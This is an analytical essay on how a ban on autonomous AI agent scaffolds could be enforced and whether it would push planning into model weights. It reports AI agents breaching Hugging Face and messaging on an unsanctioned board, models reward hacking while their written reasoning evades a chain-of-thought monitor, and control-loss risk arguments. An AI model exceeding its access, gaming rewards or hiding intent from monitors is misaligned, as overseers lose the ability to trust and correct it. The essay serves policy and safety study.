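A cloud company could start by checking its customers' identities, as banks already do under know-your-customer rules. Goemans and colleagues discuss extending such rules to cloud computing. The checks would give investigators a customer's name, but not a description of what the customer runs. Critics have also objected that these checks conflict with other rules, such as privacy rules.

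Another option is to inspect the content of the work. For customers who use a hosted model, an automated system could keep and examine logs only when a highly precise filter detected a particular misuse, such as pathogen development. This would suit a ban on specific acts better than a ban on unsupervised loops, since an agent in such a loop may be doing something with no suspicious content, such as repairing a login page. For customers who rent bare hardware, inspection might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is processing it. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially realistic.

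Monitoring patterns of computation intrudes less on privacy but also reveals less. An agent that searches large amounts of code for security flaws may use an unusual amount of computation, although Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether a cloud company would notice. The company almost certainly wouldn't notice the overnight bug-fixer. If the bug-fixer called a model hosted elsewhere, its rented machine would spend much of the night waiting for replies.

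Goemans and colleagues think these methods are most promising when combined. Suspicious content together with a spike in computation might justify reviewing selected logs, unless the activity fits the legitimate business of a verified customer. In the example with 10 million accounts, a second, independent check that was just as accurate would leave about 980 banned agents and 1,000 lawful users flagged, so about half of the flags would be right. Real checks would make some of the same mistakes. For example, a security firm that tests its clients' software might trigger both, and its verified identity would then be the main way to tell it from a criminal.

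### Repositories and the right to publish code

Code-hosting companies such as GitHub can see a scaffold's code, but they generally can't tell who runs it or why. They could remove a project voluntarily or under a court order, but anyone who had already copied it would keep a working version. Other people could also easily rewrite it, since a useful scaffold can be about 100 lines long. Removal would also take the code away from researchers who use it to test models for dangerous abilities.

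In the United States, a ban on publishing scaffolds would also face a constitutional objection. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that encryption source code was expression and that the government's licensing rules for publishing it violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a replacement. But in 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

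The government can still regulate protected speech in some ways. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court reasoned that the law behind the order regulated what the program did when someone ran it, not the ideas the code expressed. To defend such a law, the government must show that the restriction serves a substantial interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

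Supporters of a ban could rely on *Corley*, since they object to what a scaffold does. But the DVD program in *Corley* was made to bypass copy protection, whereas most people use scaffolds for ordinary work. And if anyone can rewrite a scaffold from a description, removing the code may restrict a lot of speech for little benefit. Banning the descriptions too would be even harder to defend, because it would prohibit research papers and tutorials.

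A law that regulated how people operate scaffolds would avoid much of this problem. For example, if it prohibited agents from making payments without consent, programmers could still publish, study and criticise the code. Free-speech questions would return if the law restricted agents that write or post material for their users. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, observes that the AI AGENT Act's narrow focus on commerce helps it avoid the most serious First Amendment arguments.

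### Identifying agents on websites

A website deals with an agent when the agent buys or posts something, but may not know that the visitor is an agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose giving each running agent an identifier, much as an aircraft has a tail number. The identifier could link to certificates that state what tools the agent has and how much autonomy its operator has authorised. It could also link to the person or company responsible, whose name a trusted intermediary might hold and release only when necessary. It could connect sub-agents to the agent that started them, which a login token for a single website cannot do.

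Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents. Websites could attract agents to these channels by offering them faster access than people get. If malicious text began spreading from one agent to another, a website could close its agent channel and keep the ordinary site open for people. But agents are getting better at using ordinary pages, which gives their operators less reason to adopt a separate channel.

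Identifiers work well for agents whose operators want to cooperate, but someone running a banned agent has no reason to use one. A website could refuse any agent without an identifier, but human visitors don't have identifiers either, so the website would still need a way to tell the two apart. Chan and colleagues consider CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to exclude bots, unreliable. A website could also flag very fast browsing, but that would catch some people who use software to fill in forms. *AI Identity* (2026) rules out recognising a particular agent by its behaviour, because the same instruction can lead to different actions each time.

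Certificates could give false reassurance. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that websites with a privacy certificate from the company now called TrustArc were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Linking agents to real identities also reduces anonymity, which could discourage whistleblowers.

According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the AI AGENT Act would require agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify suitable technical standards. Goodman doubts that the technology is ready, partly because researchers still lack a reliable way to determine why an agent acted as it did.

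### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon has already tried to keep agents out of its store. The AI company Perplexity released a browser called Comet in 2025 with an optional Assistant that can shop for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of a page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating it. A browser normally sends websites a short label called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it.

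Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a judge granted a preliminary injunction to stop Perplexity from using the Assistant on Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Its decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The judges treated the Assistant as a tool and concluded that the customer was the one using it to access the site. Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the customer's computer but, on the evidence before the court, did not communicate directly with Amazon's.

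The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading. The court stressed that its decision covered only these laws and facts, and left open whether a company could be liable for its agent's actions in other ways. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

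A ban that relied on existing hacking law would therefore have a weak legal basis, at least in the western states in the Ninth Circuit. A new statute would have to specify whether it applies to the customer, the company that made the scaffold or the company whose servers determine the agent's next click. If a legislature copied the word "accesses" without defining it, courts might hold only the customer responsible.

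Amazon can still use contracts and technical blocks to keep agents out. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. In the complaint, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also says Muse does not identify itself while browsing, yet Muse's users began seeing a notice that an unauthorised agent had broken Amazon's terms, so websites can recognise at least some undeclared agents. A widely used commercial agent is probably easier to recognise than one written by a single programmer.

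Amazon also has commercial reasons to exclude these agents. It sells its own AI agents, and it complains that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A government that left enforcement to websites would be relying on companies that may block a competitor's harmless agent and admit a partner's risky one.

### Lessons from ticket-buying software

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, to stop brokers from using software to buy large numbers of tickets and resell them. The law prohibits circumventing the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, so it addresses what software does more than what type of software it is.

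The FTC has rarely enforced this law. When the agency sued the broker Key Investment Group in August 2025, the National Consumers League counted the case as only the second enforcement in nearly a decade. The FTC alleges that the broker unlawfully evaded purchase limits on concerts, including Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. It alleges that the broker used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Swift concert with a six-ticket limit (Claims Journal, 2025).

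That is an average of 5.6 tickets per account. Every account could have stayed within the limit, and only someone who knew that the same broker controlled them all would have seen the pattern. A cap on an agent's unsupervised actions would be hard to enforce for the same reason if one person spread their work over many accounts. This is a good argument for identifiers that connect accounts and sub-agents to a responsible person.

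Key Investment Group says the law does not apply because it used no bots. It has also sued the FTC, and Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al* reports that in April 2026 a judge refused to let the agency end that constitutional challenge by claiming sovereign immunity. If a law named after bots led to this dispute, a ban on "agents" would probably lead to many more. Lawmakers could reduce the number of disputes by prohibiting the result, whether a person or a program produced it.

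Ticketmaster was best placed to see what brokers were doing. According to PYMNTS, the FTC's complaint alleges that Ticketmaster had flagged this broker and others by 2018 for using thousands of accounts, but warned internally that stricter enforcement could have a "serious negative economic impact". The FTC later sued Ticketmaster and its owner as well, and Inside Privacy reports that the suit includes claims under the BOTS Act for failing to stop brokers from getting around Ticketmaster's security measures. A ban on agents might likewise need to impose duties on websites and model providers, because they can profit from the activity that the government expects them to police.

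Small penalties weaken the deterrent. Interspace Music's *Ticket Broker Elite Events Settles FTC BOTS Act Allegations for $300,000* describes a proposed settlement with another broker, which allegedly evaded ticket limits for 2,400 events. The order imposes a $10.7 million penalty but suspends all except $300,000, or $125 per event, provided that the principals told the truth about the company's finances.

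### Employers and laboratories

The organisation that deploys an agent can see the most of what it does. A software company can look up whether its developer switched off the approval check, read the log of the overnight run and lock the setting so that the check stays on. Under the reported Chinese notices about OpenClaw, state bodies had to report installations on office computers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advises companies to list their agents and the passwords and networks those agents can use, and to require suppliers to keep logs and report incidents. Inspectors could ask for the same records.

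This works for organisations that want to comply, or that fear an audit. But an employer may prefer not to find out about a practice that saves it money, and a freelance programmer has no employer to check on them.

AI laboratories are a special case because one company may develop the model, provide access to it, own the computers and deploy the agent. An internal run then involves no outside provider or cloud company that could report it. Safety researchers also legitimately need to run agents with few safeguards to find out what those agents can do. An inspector would struggle to tell a careful test from a prohibited run by looking at the software alone.

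Hugging Face was the first to disclose the July breach of its systems, and OpenAI did not report that the agents were its own until five days later. Davis Wright Tremaine cites a later METR investigation, which found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, no outside website could have noticed them. The resident auditors in Khanna's bill would address this gap if they could see internal runs as they happened.

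### Use across borders

An agent's work can easily involve several countries. A user in France might run a scaffold on a server in Singapore, call a model in the United States and place an order with a shop in Japan. If only France banned the agent, French officials could act against the user but would need help from abroad to obtain the server's records. If only the United States banned it, the American provider could close the account, but the user could switch to a model from another country.

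The United States has more influence over leading closed models than most countries because many of their providers are American. It has much less influence over GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Chinese companies developed these models, and people around the world can download their parameters. An American ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting them, but it couldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

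International agreement would help most with training and large data centres, because there are relatively few of them. It would help less with small scaffolds on personal computers, because a government would struggle to find these even where it had full authority over them. A country acting alone would enforce a ban most effectively against organisations with offices, staff and bank accounts inside its borders, though many of these would probably comply without enforcement.

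## Would a ban on scaffolds push agency into the model itself?

If a ban restricts planners, memory stores and teams of sub-agents written as ordinary software, a company could try to build the same product legally by training the model to do that work itself. Some researchers would consider this worse, because people can read a scaffold's files but cannot read a plan in a model's weights.

### Two ways to fix the login bug

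Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, call the two designs pipeline-based and model-native. They write π_θ for the model's policy, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible actions when its weights are θ. In a pipeline-based agent, the action *a* is

*a* = *f*_pipeline(π_θ).

Here *f*_pipeline is a human-written program or prompt that constrains what the model's output can do. In a model-native agent, π_agent ≡ π_θ, so the agent's policy is the model's policy.

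In a pipeline-based version of the overnight run, the developer writes the goal in a file: make the failing tests in auth.ts pass without touching the payments code. A program sends this to the model, asks for a plan and saves the reply as a list of steps. It then calls the model once for each step, adds each result to a notes file, and has a second model compare the result with the goal before continuing. Anthropic built a larger system like this, in which one agent expanded a short request into a specification, another wrote the code and a third tested it. The agents communicated through files, including one that defined when the work was finished. That file listed 27 criteria for a single part of a game-making program. Anyone could read the files in order to see why the code had changed, and could also rewrite the goal or delete a step.

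In a model-native version, the model receives the same goal and access to the command line. It might output a script that runs the tests, keeps only the error messages and tries two different edits. No program prompts it to plan first. The model's output also determines when to save a note, start a sub-agent or stop. An inspector can still see the goal, the commands and any written reasoning the provider discloses, but the process that selected the commands is inside the weights. A small scaffold still has to run the commands, because the model produces only text.

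### The case for readable agents

In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that pipeline-based language agents make a catastrophic loss of control much less likely. Their argument starts with how AI systems get their goals. Researchers once tried to train a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent can take the instruction in English, and its model can interpret "stack" well enough to rule out flipping.

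Language agents should also be better at distinguishing means from ends. In another experiment, a system trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use. An agent whose file records that keys are for opening chests has no reason to do this. Finally, people can read the agent's stored beliefs and plans, or have a less capable AI screen them for signs of power-seeking.

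Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the effect with four probabilities from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, all of which assume that someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. They are the probability that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then seek power (0.65), that this permanently disempowers humanity (0.4), and that the result is an existential catastrophe (0.95). Multiplying them gives about 10%. If language agents cut the first and third to a tenth and halve the second, the result is

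0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%.

Smaller reductions give 1.9%. The estimated risk falls by a factor of five to 200, depending on the size of the reductions, which were chosen by judgment. The calculation shows how the argument works but is not evidence that it is right.

A related argument is that people can read and change the goal and planning procedure a programmer writes into a scaffold, whereas developers have to infer what goals a model has acquired if training selects whichever model succeeds most often. For a given level of ability, a weaker model in an elaborate scaffold would then be safer than a stronger model in a simple one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini likewise suggest improving agents' memory and tools instead of the underlying model, though they concede that it may be safer not to develop agents at all. On this view, a law that prohibited elaborate scaffolds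 but left training alone would restrict the safer source of agency.

### Can people rely on what they read?

A plan file shows what the model wrote, which may not match the computation that produced its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied in 2023 that a model inside a scaffold has no reason to mislead, because nobody tells it that its outputs are driving an agent. They added that the model could pursue a long scheme only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first argument is out of date, because models now receive a list of tools with each request and developers train them in environments where they act.

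*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against trusting written reasoning. Yan and Hewitt trained three open-weight models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the model earned reward only by exceeding it. In a coding task, the model earned reward for solutions that passed some of the tests and failed others. The models learned to do what the incorrect reward favoured in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. The models trained on the incorrect reward often still discussed the stated task in their written reasoning. In some cases, a model reasoned about how to stay within the word limit and then wrote an answer three times that long. A monitoring model that read the reasoning flagged only 18%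 of the cases in which a model had exploited the reward.

The monitor in this experiment did not see the final answers. If it had, it could have caught every overlong answer by counting words, so the result shows the risk of monitoring reasoning alone. The researchers also set the wrong rewards on purpose, but developers make such mistakes by accident too. Reading an agent's goal file would help no more than reading the reasoning did, because the file would contain the stated task.

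*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites evidence that models often settle on an answer early and that the rest of their written reasoning is for show. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* is more optimistic about difficult tasks. It responds that studies like this often use tasks that models could do without writing anything down, whereas on a hard enough task the model needs the text as working memory. If so, written reasoning should be better at revealing a complicated scheme than a small act of cheating. Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading models' reasoning has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warn that changes in training or larger systems could end this. Models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can also solve more problems without written reasoning, so tasks must be harder before the text becomes necessary.

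Scaffolds have their own problems with transparency. When an Anthropic engineer tried to simplify the three-agent system by removing many parts at once, it performed worse and he or she could not easily tell which parts had mattered. Removing them one at a time worked better. The hundreds of agents in the July breach of Hugging Face exchanged far more messages than a person could follow as they appeared. Programs such as ReCreate, which automatically rewrite scaffolds to improve results, could also produce instructions that work for reasons nobody understands.

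Not all training makes a system harder to inspect. If a model proposes mathematical proofs and a separate program checks them, nobody needs to know how the model found them. Developers can also reward each step that a reviewer approves, not just the final result, which gives the model less incentive to learn methods the reviewer would reject. Yan and Hewitt found a partial remedy for the problem they identified. They had a language model infer what the reward favoured from a sample of training attempts and scores, and add that description to the training prompts. The monitor's detection scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. One model then wrote in its reasoning, "We need to produce buggy solution."

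### How training took over part of the scaffold's work

Most of the case for readable agents dates from 2023, when scaffolds supplied much of the planning. That year, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* predicted that agents would be easy to interpret because they "think in English". A commenter on the post later observed that models turned out to need specialised training to reason well step by step.

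Sang and colleagues trace this change through OpenAI's o1, which learned to plan through large-scale reinforcement learning, and o3, which learned when to use tools. DeepSeek's R1 showed that rewarding only the final outcome could be enough to train reasoning, which made training much cheaper because people no longer had to write out every step for the model to imitate. The change also shows in research products. Google's first Deep Research product followed a hand-built sequence of searches, while OpenAI's used a model trained to direct the research itself.

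Memory has changed in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two Claude models that could save notes while playing a Pokémon game. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town. Its 31 files read like a transcript of what other characters said, and two were almost identical. Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges. In both cases the model chose what to record, but people could read the notes. Some experimental systems go further and store memories as numbers inside the model, which people cannot read directly.

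Better models have made some parts of scaffolds unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end long jobs too early as its context window filled up, so Anthropic had the scaffold clear the window and start again from a written handover. Opus 4.5 did not need this. With Opus 4.6, an Anthropic engineer also stopped making the scaffold split work into single features, and the coding agent still worked coherently for more than two hours. But the scaffold's planner and tester remained useful. In a music program, the tester found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. The engineer concludes that better models change which scaffolds are useful without reducing the number of useful ones.

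The scaffold also remains the place to set limits. It receives every command-line action as a string of text, whereas a dedicated email tool has separate fields for the recipient and the message, which the scaffold can check, log or hold for approval. Anthropic recommends such tools for actions that are hard to reverse. But it also recommends letting models write code that passes results from one tool to another without returning them to the context window. This raised Opus 4.6's score on a web-browsing benchmark from 45.3% to 61.6%. The model's transcript then contains the code and its final output, but not all the intermediate results.

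### Which bans would speed up the shift?

Even without a ban, developers moved planning into models because doing so was cheaper and worked better. A ban could speed this up, depending on what it covered.

A law that allowed simple loops but banned elaborate scaffolds would do the most to push agency into the model. Sang and colleagues describe methods for recording how a team of agents solves problems and then training a single model on the records. The trained model can do the coordinated work without the outside software. A company could therefore run it in a legal loop of 100 lines and sell much the same product, with the planning now in the model's weights instead of in code that people can read.

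A ban on all loops would be harder to avoid through training, because even the best model cannot edit a file without software to carry out its output. A provider might run the tools on its own servers and return everything as one long reply, so the law would have to treat that as a loop too. Providers' remaining incentive would be to train models to reason more before they answer.

Both kinds of ban would have to address training, because training an agent involves running one. In reinforcement learning for tool use, the developer repeatedly runs the model in a loop with tools and rewards the runs that succeed. If the law exempted these runs, frontier companies could keep training agency into their models while a hobbyist could not legally run a planner. If the law covered them, it would stop much of current model training and come close to the proposed ban on long-term planners.

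### What happens if the ban fails or ends?

The worry about a planning overhang, in which capability held back by a ban arrives suddenly once people can build agents again, would be serious under four conditions:

- Models keep improving at skills that agents need while the ban is in force.
- A scaffold would add a lot of capability to the improved models.
- People can build and deploy that scaffold quickly.
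- Safeguards have not improved enough in the meantime.

Models would probably keep improving if the law did not restrict training, since people also want chatbots to plan and code better. It is less certain whether scaffolds would then add much. Anthropic tested compaction, which replaces old material with a summary, on the same web-browsing benchmark. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large its compaction budget, but with the same set-up Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. A ban on compaction might have lowered performance only slightly when Sonnet 4.5 was new, but much more two models later. The abandoned context resets are the opposite case, because a ban on them would no longer have limited agents by the time Opus 4.5 appeared.

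The earlier Terminal-Bench results suggest that performance would jump modestly when a ban on elaborate scaffolds was repealed. If the law had allowed only the weaker of the two scaffolds while GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5, switching to the better scaffold after repeal would have added about half as many points as the new model had added during the ban. Repealing a total ban would cause a much larger jump, because people would go from chatbots to full agents all at once.

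The first scaffolds would appear quickly. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* reports that BabyAGI, an early agent program, took about three days to make, with GPT-4 writing the code. Most businesses would need longer to connect agents to their systems and train staff to supervise them. Criminals could move faster, so misuse might spread before ordinary benefits did.

Even when all four conditions hold, a ban may still delay progress in agents. Suppose agents make no progress during a two-year ban and then make a year's worth in the three months after repeal. They would then be 15 months behind where they would have been without the ban, but regulators and defenders would have only three months to adapt to a year's change. Whether the delay is worth the faster change afterwards depends on what people do during the ban. Researchers could use the time to develop safeguards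 if the law let them run agents in sealed environments, but otherwise they would have little to study.

Lawmakers could reduce the jump by ending the ban in stages, for example by raising the number of actions an agent may take without consent. This would not help if the ban failed because someone ignored it. That person could have a capable agent while everyone else had no experience defending against one.

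### What would the law have to say about training?

The simplest way to avoid favouring agency trained into the model is to apply the same limit wherever the plan comes from. If the law limits how many consequential actions an agent takes without consent, the limit applies equally whether the planner is in a file or in the weights. A law could go further and allow more unsupervised actions to agents with readable plans and dedicated tools for irreversible steps. It would then need to require tests of whether those plans predict what the agent does, or companies could add plan files that have little to do with its behaviour.

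The law would also have to state whether training runs count as running an agent. It could permit them under a licence that requires developers to report what they reward and how long the training tasks last. Regulators could combine this with rules that protect written reasoning. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. Yan and Hewitt cite several studies in which training a model against a monitor made its reasoning less revealing, so penalising alarming thoughts may remove the warning without stopping the behaviour.

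New model designs could make written reasoning less important. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of computation a model can perform without writing anything readable. The reports would cover both products and internal prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators could verify the reports by interviewing employees, without seeing the design. Redwood also wants stress tests in which evaluators prompt or train a model to carry out a harmful side task while hiding it from a monitor.

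Companies already disclose some relevant information, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered all four indicators it recommends. Competition may make companies less willing to keep reasoning readable. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that reasoning in a form other than human language might give similar performance at lower cost. They call the cost of staying readable the "monitorability tax". A voluntary agreement may be enough if this tax is small. If it is large, a company that keeps its reasoning readable could lose customers to one that does not, and governments would probably need binding rules that also cover foreign competitors.

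Rules on training would mostly affect the few companies that build frontier models. Someone with an open-weight model could still train it further in private, but writing a scaffold would usually be easier and cheaper.
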